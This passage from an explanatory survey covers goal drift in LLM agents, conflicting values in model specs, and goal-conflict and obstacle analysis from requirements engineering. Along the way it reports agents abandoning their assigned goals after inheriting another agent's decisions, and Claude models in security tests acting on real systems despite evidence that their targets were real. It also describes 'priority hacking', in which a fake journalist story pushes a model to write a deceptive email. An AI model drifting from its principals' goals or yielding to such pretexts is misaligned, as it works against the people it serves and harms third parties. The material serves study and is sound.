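Here "assigned" is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, and "opposed" is the money in stocks that serve the other goal. An agent with 80 per cent of its budget in the first group and 20 per cent in the second has a drift of 0.2.

| Experiment | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 steps of outside pressure | GPT-4o-mini drifted, while seven newer models or versions stayed close to zero |
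| A newer model takes over after GPT-4o-mini has drifted | Qwen3-235B and standard Gemini 2.5 Flash usually drifted further; only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the assigned goal |
| The agent minimises emissions for 16 or 32 steps, then has to switch to profit | The newer models recognised the switch, but several did not carry it out fully |
| The system message changes from profit to emissions after 15 steps | Qwen3-235B and standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit; Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched |

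The takeover results matter for companies that pass a task from one agent to another. The new agent's system message still contained the right goal, but its context included the earlier agent's decisions, and some models followed the same pattern.

In the third experiment, cutting emissions was a temporary subgoal, and the agents had to recognise for themselves when it ended. In a harder version, the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini ten steps after the switch. Following a 32-step emissions phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others put new money into profitable stocks but did not sell the low-emission stocks they already held. If such an agent held 100 units of low-emission stock and received 10 new units at each of ten steps, its drift would still be 0.5 at the end even if it invested every new unit for profit, because the old stock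 would make up half of its holdings.

Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the system message explicitly told agents to use the whole budget, including stocks they already held. When the researchers removed that requirement in the takeover experiment, GPT-5-mini drifted noticeably more, and most other models drifted about the same amount or slightly more. Some apparent drift is therefore a response to an incomplete specification.

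The researchers repeated several experiments in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while hospital messages and patient deaths pushed them to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered better after a takeover than they had in the stock-market experiments. The scenario also shows a weakness in the definition of drift, which depends only on whether an agent follows its system message, whatever the message asks for. An agent that moves a critically ill, uninsured patient to the front counts as drifting, though many people would prefer it to do so.

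Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, use a narrower definition, in which a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall goal. One of their search agents had to identify an actress and then use her name to answer a question. Its first search identified her, but it then made three more searches about the same film. In a team of agents, a checking agent may keep rejecting good answers because its role is to admit only answers beyond doubt. The maze agent that gathered surplus keys had a similar fault, but it learned its priority in training, while these agents' priorities shift during a single task.

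One proposed remedy is a second agent that watches the first and steers it back when it drifts from the task. The second agent quickly estimates whether stepping in would change the outcome, then reasons more slowly about what to do. Across seven sets of questions, an untrained steering agent improved results by 1.84 points and a trained one by 6.66, with fewer than one intervention per task on average. In a team of five agents, the untrained version made results worse, while the trained one improved them by 5.34 points. Training rewarded correct final answers rather than less drift, so some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning that any competent helper would add.

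### Do models have a stable order of priorities?

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable*, argue that a model has no single order of priorities. They represent its preferences as a graph whose points are instructions and values. In a context C, an arrow runs from A₁ to A₂ if

M(D, A₁, C) > M(D, A₂, C)

where D is the model's decision and M measures how strongly that decision favours each option. The researchers leave M open, so the graph is more a way of thinking than something to calculate. A novelist's request may put creativity above factual accuracy, for example, while a researcher's request reverses the arrow. Arrows may also form a cycle, in which A₁ beats A₂, A₂ beats A₃ and A₃ beats A₁.

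If context determines how a model orders its priorities, an attacker can choose a context that favours the attack. Tang and colleagues call this priority hacking. In their example, someone claims to be a journalist exposing a company that dumps toxic waste, and asks for an email that will trick an employee into sending documents. The attacker hopes the model will put justice above its rule against helping with deception. Tang and colleagues offer only worked examples and no experiments.

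Experiments by other researchers support the claim about context. In WHOWINS, moving a line to another message often changed which instruction the model followed. Menon and colleagues also gave agents contradictory goals in the system message and the user's message. Qwen3-235B followed the system message more often than any model except GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, yet it abandoned the system message's goal after inheriting another agent's drift. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually followed the user in the direct test, but reliably switched goals when the system message itself changed. A ranking measured in one context therefore poorly predicted behaviour in another.

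The evidence for cycles is weaker. Suppose a model always follows the later of two lines. Then B beats A when A comes first, C beats B when B comes first, and A beats C when C comes first. These results don't show a cycle, because the lines' order changes between conflicts, which makes each conflict a different context. With all three lines in one fixed order, the model follows the last.

A graph of pairs also leaves out information. One model might rank A, B and C in a random order each time, while another uses the order A, B, C half the time and C, B, A the other half. Both would split evenly on every pair, but when all three conflict, the first would pick each a third of the time and the second would never pick B. Laddha and colleagues found that forecasts of larger conflicts from pairs improved for every configuration once they included the task's position. Even a forecast based on the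 observed results for each combination and order was right about the winner in only 44 to 70 per cent of replies, so the outcome can depend heavily on chance even where the graph shows a single arrow.

Training can still make a model's priorities more consistent. GPT-5.1 kept to its assigned goal in nearly all of the stock-market tests, and gpt-oss usually followed the operator. These results are evidence that context does not always determine what a model prioritizes, but they do not show that any model has a fixed order of priorities.

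Tang and colleagues recommend that an agent check a user's claims against trusted outside sources before acting on them. This would help if the toxic-waste story were false, but not if the story were true and the deceptive email were still unacceptable. Checking facts may also leave an agent's priorities unchanged. In Anthropic's replays, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 usually carried on despite evidence that its target was real.

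### Conflicts inside the developers' rulebooks

Developers write documents describing how their models should behave, and the principles in these documents can also conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a search for such conflicts. The researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model has to put one value ahead of another, and compared the responses of twelve leading models.

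The researchers found contradictory principles, ambiguous wording, and guidance too coarse to separate better responses from worse ones in the models' specifications. Models broke their specifications 5 to 13 times as often in scenarios where the twelve models disagreed strongly, so disagreement is a useful sign of where to look for problems. For instance, if 1 per cent of responses broke the rules in ordinary scenarios, a reviewer would find 50 to 130 violations in 1,000 responses from high-disagreement scenarios, compared with 10 in 1,000 from ordinary ones. The method could miss a flaw that all twelve models handle in the same way. Because every scenario forces a choice between values, the results do not show how often such conflicts arise in everyday use.

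The study also found that model families differ consistently in which values they prioritize. When a rulebook leaves a choice open, something else in a model's training determines which value takes priority. That priority may be unintended, as with the order of instructions.

### How OpenAI's Model Spec orders its values

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* started from the company's aims to empower developers and users, prevent serious harm, and protect itself from legal and reputational damage. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI explains that benefiting humanity is its own goal and not one that models should pursue on their own judgement. Models should instead follow a chain of command, OpenAI's form of instruction hierarchy. Otherwise, the company argues, it would have to decide moral questions on everyone's behalf. The chain of command limits conflicts between instructions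 and a model's own idea of the common good, but someone still has to settle conflicts among the rules.

The 29 October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec groups its guidance under five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI made the change because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises what each value requires.

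| Value | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness to human intent | Understand what matters to people and help them pursue it |
| Harm minimisation | Keep within firm safety limits and consider foreseeable consequences |
| Honesty and transparency | Be truthful about what it knows, what it does and where it is unsure |
| Human agency | Help people understand, choose and act for themselves |
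| Care | Consider everyone affected, follow social and professional norms, and work reliably |

OpenAI calls faithfulness the foundation, but the list of values is not a strict ranking. The safety limits belong to the second value and restrict what developers and users can ask for under the first. The chain of command settles conflicts between instructions. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both.

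Each rule in OpenAI's Model Spec also has a level that determines who can override it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old one and found the chain of command essentially unchanged. Root-level rules come only from the Spec, and neither developers nor users can override them. Users can override user-level principles by saying so explicitly. Guidelines are weaker defaults that context alone can override.

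Moving a rule to a different level can therefore change its priority without changing its content. OpenAI moved one principle, that a model should control and report the side effects of its actions, from the root level to the user level. But a root-level rule requires the model to treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. In the security tests where Claude models entered real systems, a rule like this would have conflicted with the assumption that those systems were simulated.

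Some conflicts remain a matter of judgement. If a user asks for help with an angry email and may regret sending it, faithfulness to the request conflicts with care for the user. The Spec allows the model to mention this, but the decision belongs to the user. Mowshowitz notes that the five values frequently conflict, and objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. Clear examples still help show what a rule means, but the contradictions and ambiguities in the stress test came from scenarios designed to force a choice.

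OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, about an earlier version of the Spec, describes collecting difficult prompts to test how well models follow each principle. Results for individual principles would not necessarily show which one a model puts first when two conflict. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing Reuters, reports in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI's current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec and that the company is exploring new ways to train them on its principles.

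## Finding conflicts between goals before a system runs

Researchers found the conflicts in developers' rulebooks by comparing how trained models responded to scenarios they had generated. Engineers can also look for conflicts in the goals themselves before anyone builds the system. This is part of requirements engineering, the work of establishing what a system should achieve. *Requirements Engineering in the Year 00* (van Lamsweerde, 2000) cites a 1981 estimate that correcting a requirements error late could cost up to 200 times as much as correcting it during requirements engineering.

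van Lamsweerde and colleagues developed a method called KAOS, short for "Keep All Objectives Satisfied". An analyst breaks broad goals into narrower ones, assigns each narrow goal to one part of the system, and then searches for circumstances in which the goals would conflict or fail.

### Breaking a goal into parts

One of van Lamsweerde's examples is a train control system for BART, the railway of the San Francisco Bay Area. He started with a written description of the planned system and used phrases such as "purpose" and "in order to" to identify its goals, which included carrying more passengers, limiting costs and transporting people safely. One safety goal was that a train should always stay far enough behind the train in front to avoid hitting it if the front train stopped suddenly.

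An analyst then extends the list by asking how and why. Asking how the trains could keep a safe distance produces subgoals, such as sending each train safe speed commands and making sure it responds to them safely. If the analyst writes the goals in formal logic, a proof can show whether the subgoals are enough to achieve the original goal.

Asking why a goal exists can reveal a missing goal. The BART description stated that trains must not enter a closed gate. This rule is meant to keep trains from running onto a switch that is set the wrong way, but it works only if the gate is closed whenever the switch is set the wrong way. The goals van Lamsweerde first took from the description did not include that requirement.

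The analyst stops dividing a goal when one program, device or person can be responsible for it. A goal assigned to the new software becomes a requirement, while a goal assigned to anything else becomes an assumption because the software cannot enforce it. Different assignments lead to different designs. In the BART description, a central system calculates safe accelerations, but each train could instead receive the position of the train ahead and calculate its own.

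### Goals that conflict only in some circumstances

In *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering*, van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier (1998) studied what they called divergence, a kind of conflict that is less obvious than a flat contradiction. Divergent goals are compatible in general but become incompatible in a particular situation, called a boundary condition.

Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues (2016), in *Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking*, give the formal definition. Let Dom be the known facts about the system's surroundings. Goals G₁ to Gₙ are divergent if there is a boundary condition B that meets three requirements:

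1. {Dom, B, G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ} ⊨ false
2. {Dom, B, all the goals except Gᵢ} ⊭ false, for every i
3. B is not simply ¬(G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ)

The symbol ⊨ means "logically implies", so the first line means that the goals cannot all be met when B holds. The second line requires that removing any one goal ends the contradiction, so every goal must contribute to the conflict. It also ensures that B can occur, because if B contradicted the known facts, the contradiction would remain after a goal was removed. The third line rules out the trivial case in which B means only that the goals are not all met.

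The definition also covers conflicts among three or more goals, such as the three errands that share one battery charge. If each errand uses 30 per cent of the battery and the robot cannot recharge, the boundary condition is that it sets out with less than 90 per cent charge. Checking the goals in pairs would find a conflict only if the starting charge were below 60 per cent.

### Deriving a boundary condition for an emergency cooling system

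In van Lamsweerde and Letier (2003), in *From Object Orientation to Goal Orientation*, the example is a nuclear plant's safety injection system, which responds to a loss of coolant. Two of its goals concern the signal that starts the injection:

- The signal should be on when, and only when, the water pressure is below a mark called "Low".
- The signal should be off during normal start-up and cool-down.

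van Lamsweerde and Letier obtain the boundary condition from a ready-made logical pattern. An analyst can reach the same result by working backwards from a failure of the second goal:

1. If the second goal fails, then at some time the plant is starting up or cooling down and the signal is on.
2. By the first goal, the signal is on whenever the pressure is below "Low".
3. The analyst can therefore replace "the signal is on" with "the pressure is below Low".

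The result is

◊((start-up ∨ cool-down) ∧ pressure < Low)

where ◊ means "at some time" and ∨ means "or". In this situation the first goal requires the signal to be on and the second requires it to be off. If the analyst removes either goal, the system can meet the other. Logic alone cannot settle whether the situation ever arises. For that, the analyst needs to know whether the pressure can be low while the plant is starting up or cooling down.

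The boundary condition also shows that the first goal uses low pressure as a proxy for loss of coolant. The goal came from a broader one, to inject water when the plant loses coolant, and the assumption that pressure is low exactly when coolant has been lost. That assumption is false if pressure is also low during a normal start-up.

van Lamsweerde and Letier resolve the conflict by weakening the first goal, so that low pressure turns the signal on except during start-up and cool-down. But the software cannot detect which phase the plant is in. They therefore add a block button, which an operator presses when one of these phases begins, and a reset button for when it ends. Resolving the conflict thus creates two new assumptions about the operator. If the operator forgets to press reset, low pressure will no longer start the injection during normal operation. The weakened goal also means that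 a real loss of coolant during start-up would not trigger the signal.

In the BART example, van Lamsweerde weakens the less important goal instead. To avoid uncomfortable acceleration, a train that is not slowing down must have a commanded speed more than 7 mph above its current speed. For safety, the commanded speed must also not exceed the current speed by more than an allowance that depends on the distance to the next obstacle.

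| Current speed | Allowance | Range for comfort | Range for safety | Possible commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 12 mph | Above 37 mph | Up to 42 mph | Above 37 and up to 42 mph |
| 30 mph | 5 mph | Above 37 mph | Up to 35 mph | None |

The boundary condition is that the allowance is 7 mph or less. Van Lamsweerde keeps the safety limit and drops the comfort limit only in that situation. This never trades safety for comfort, as a weighted sum can, and it still considers comfort whenever the safety limit allows, which a strict priority order does not. However, it works because both goals are limits that a command either meets or breaks, whereas crash risk is a matter of degree.

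### Automatic searches and their surplus of answers

Degiovanni, Molina and colleagues (2018) point out that ready-made patterns work only for goals written in certain forms. The 2016 method accepts a wider range of forms. A program builds a finite graph of every way to meet all the goals over time, then looks for situations that fall outside the graph.

The example is a mine pump that should be on when the water is high and off when there is methane. A person can see that these goals conflict when the water is high and methane is present. The program returned a longer condition that includes this situation but also high water with the pump off. That addition is not a conflict, because the goals as the researchers wrote them in logic only require the pump to be on at the next step, so it can still switch on in time if there is no methane. The researchers describe the result as a potential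 boundary condition that needs a further check.

Automatic searches can also return redundant conditions. Researchers have developed ways to reduce the redundancy, but the remaining conditions may still do little to help engineers correct the goals.

### Obstacles to goals that are too ideal

A goal can also fail without conflicting with any other. In *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, van Lamsweerde and Letier observe that first drafts of goals tend to be "overideal", meaning that people, devices or software are likely to violate them occasionally. Examples include a goal that reviewers return every paper within four weeks and an assumption that reviewers are reliable. A system designed around such statements has no planned response when they are false.

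Obstacle analysis searches for these failures systematically. An obstacle O to a goal G is a situation that, together with the known facts, implies that G fails:

{O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G

The obstacle must also be possible given the known facts. Van Lamsweerde and Letier treat obstacles as a special case of divergence with only one goal.

The main example is a program that schedules meetings. One of its goals is that people will eventually take part in a meeting if they are supposed to attend, have been told about it and find it convenient. To find obstacles to this goal, the analyst first negates it by imagining a person who meets all three conditions but never takes part. The analyst then identifies what taking part requires and supposes that one of these requirements is not met.

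| Known fact | Resulting obstacle |
|---|---|
| A person can take part only if the meeting is held | The organiser postpones the meeting indefinitely |
| A person takes part only if the meeting is convenient at the time | Something comes up at the last minute |
| A person takes part only if they have the right date in mind | The person believes the meeting is on another day |

In general, suppose the goal is that T must eventually follow whenever C holds, and T requires P. Then one obstacle is that C holds but P never does:

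◊(C ∧ □¬P)

Here □ means "at all later times". The analyst can repeat the step to find more specific causes. For instance, a person may have the wrong date because the invitation contained an error or because they confused two meetings. Van Lamsweerde and Letier also provide a checklist for analysts who do not want to use formal logic. Analysts can use it to check whether any information that part of the system needs might be missing, late, out of date, corrupted or confused with something else. This is quicker but does not guarantee a correct or complete list.

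Once analysts have found an obstacle, they can respond in several ways.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Weaken the goal | Expect people to attend only if they have known about the meeting for a set number of days |
| Replace the goal | Ask people when they are free, instead of relying on electronic diaries that they may not update |
| Give the task to someone else | Have a secretary answer for a participant who is too busy |
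| Prevent the obstacle | Send a reminder so that people do not forget the meeting |
| Change the surroundings | Allow people to join by video if the location is inconvenient |
| Reduce the harm | Let people who cannot come notify the organiser and be excused |

Weakening a goal can make a different goal harder to achieve. For example, if the weakened goal applies only when people get several days' notice, whoever sends the invitations now has a deadline. The method therefore requires analysts to carry each change through the rest of the goal tree. They may also leave an obstacle alone if its consequences are minor.

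### What counts as a complete list of obstacles

van Lamsweerde and Letier call a set of obstacles complete if the goal is certain to be met whenever none of them occurs. They illustrate this with an example based on a real aircraft incident. Software should enable reverse thrust, which slows the aircraft, when it is moving along the runway. The software cannot observe this directly, so its requirement is to enable reverse thrust when the wheels are turning. This depends on an assumption that the wheels turn whenever the aircraft is moving on the runway.

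The analysts know of three things that would stop the wheels from turning: the wheels may not be out, they may be blocked, or the aircraft may be aquaplaning (sliding on a film of water). The analysts can prove that this list is complete if they assume that nothing else could stop the wheels. If that assumption is wrong, the proof is still valid but its conclusion is false.

Wheel rotation was a proxy for movement, much as Cruise's software used the side of the impact as a proxy for whether the way was clear. Negating the assumption behind either proxy would have given an analyst a reason to look for exceptions. But the analyst can derive aquaplaning as an obstacle only if they already know that it stops wheels from turning.

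The paper's largest test uses the London Ambulance Service's computerised dispatch system, which failed twice, in October and November 1992. Van Lamsweerde and Letier reconstructed the system's goals from the official inquiry report and derived obstacles to each of the most specific goals. These obstacles covered the problems from both failures, as well as many that could have occurred but did not.

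One obstacle was that a crew might take a different ambulance from the one the system had allocated. This was possible because the order sent to the ambulance station included the incident's location. The analysts proposed removing the location from the order and displaying it only inside the allocated ambulance. Another obstacle was that an ambulance on its way to one incident might be reassigned to another.

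The result shows that the method can identify relevant obstacles for a real system. It is weaker evidence that the method would have predicted the failures, because the analysts took the goals from the same report that described what went wrong. A stronger test would give analysts only documents written before the failures and count the problems they found and missed.

### Treating the specification as evidence

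KAOS relies on people to find what a specification leaves out. An agent could instead treat its specification as incomplete evidence of what its designer wants. Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, applies this idea to reward functions. The agent considers which true reward functions could have led the designer to write the one it was given, based on the environment the designer had in mind.

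Suppose a designer writes a reward for a delivery robot in a yard that never has ice, and the reward does not mention ice. The robot then meets an icy path that would let it avoid a detour with a penalty of 8 points. If it takes the reward literally, ice carries no penalty, so it crosses. But the reward would have worked equally well in the original yard whether ice was harmless or dangerous, so the omission is not evidence that ice is safe. If the robot considers penalties of 0, 5 and 50 points for crossing equally likely, the average is about 18 points, and it takes the detour. The choice depends on these invented numbers. If the largest possible penalty were only 10 points, the average would be 5 and the robot would cross.

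This approach assumes that the written reward works well in the environment the designer imagined and that one true reward applies to both environments. *Expectation Alignment* disputes the second assumption. Suppose a person wants a robot to reach a safe room but is mistaken about which of two switches leads there. No single reward is acceptable in both the world the person imagines and the real one, because a reward that makes the robot press the correct switch will look wrong to the person, and one that looks right will send the robot to an unsafe room.

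The paper's alternative is to infer which places the person expects the robot to visit or avoid. The robot needs a model of what the person believes about the world. It works out every best plan for the written reward in that model, then sorts places into two groups:

- Places that none of these plans visits may be forbidden.
- Places that all of these plans visit may be goals.

Both lists are deliberately too long. The robot looks for a real plan that avoids everything on the first list and visits everything on the second. If it cannot find one, it asks the person about the places that cause the difficulty.

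For example, a person who tells a robot to go to an exit may believe that a corridor is the only way there. The robot also knows a shortcut through a workshop. No route the person knows of uses the workshop, so the robot treats it as possibly forbidden and takes the corridor without asking. If the corridor is blocked, the robot has to ask whether it may enter the workshop or whether it must pass through the corridor.

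The researchers tested the method on five types of grid world, each in four sizes. The robot needed between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, and even the largest grids, with up to 144 squares, took less than five minutes. The researchers compared it with two other methods:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Expectation Alignment | Violated no expectations, which the method guarantees if its assumptions hold |
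| A simplified form of inverse reward design, which asks no questions | Violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average |
| Minimax-regret querying, an earlier method that asks users which side effects matter | Solved no problem within the 30-minute limit |

The second row is an unfair test of inverse reward design because the researchers left out its slow step, estimating how likely each possible true reward is. They instead gave fixed positive and negative rewards to the places on the two lists. The comparison mainly shows the value of asking questions. Getting correct answers was also easier than it would be in practice, because a program answered every question correctly. A real person might not know whether an unfamiliar place matters, or might answer carelessly after the tenth question.

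A more serious limitation is that the main method assumes people correctly predict what their reward will make the agent do in the world as they picture it. Many of the experts in the hungry-thirsty study did not. If the reward gives one point for each satisfied need and food is eight steps from water, the agent scores highest by drinking forever, both in the real world and in the expert's accurate picture of it. The robot would find no mismatch, ask nothing and never eat. Inverse reward design would have similar trouble because the reward fails even in the environment it was written for. An appendix to *Expectation Alignment* extends the method to people who reason less exactly, but the reported tests do not cover that version.

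The robot also needs an accurate model of the person's beliefs. The researchers supplied this model and suggest that an agent could learn it instead, but a mistake in the model could hide the expectation the agent needs to ask about.

### Using these methods with learned systems

KAOS assigns every subgoal to a part of the system that can be responsible for it, but a trained language model has no such parts. A developer can write a goal tree for how a chatbot should behave, and may well find that helpfulness and honesty conflict when a user wants praise for a bad plan. But assigning both subgoals to the model does not ensure that training will achieve either, or that the model will resolve the conflict as the developer chose.

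Obstacle analysis is better suited to the arrangements around a model, where engineers can apply it without knowing anything about the model's internal goals. In Anthropic's security tests, for example, keeping the agents within the exercise depended on the assumption that they had no internet access. Engineers using obstacle analysis would start by supposing that this assumption was false, which would give them a reason to check the connection or list the permitted targets.

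Language models might also help with the analysis by suggesting obstacles or facts that a human analyst has overlooked, though existing measurements offer limited support for this. The best models in the ConInstruct tests were good at detecting conflicts, but the researchers had created those conflicts by adding constraints that contradicted existing ones. A divergence between goals is harder to see because their wording doesn't conflict, and someone has to think of the circumstances in which the goals do.

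The 2025 stress test of developers' rulebooks comes closer to a search for boundary conditions, because each generated scenario forces a choice between two values. It can find conflicts without a formal model of the world, but it cannot prove that none remain. In a combined method, a language model could propose circumstances and facts, and a logic program could reject those that don't make the goals incompatible. A person would still have to confirm the facts, and the method would miss any circumstance the language model didn't propose.
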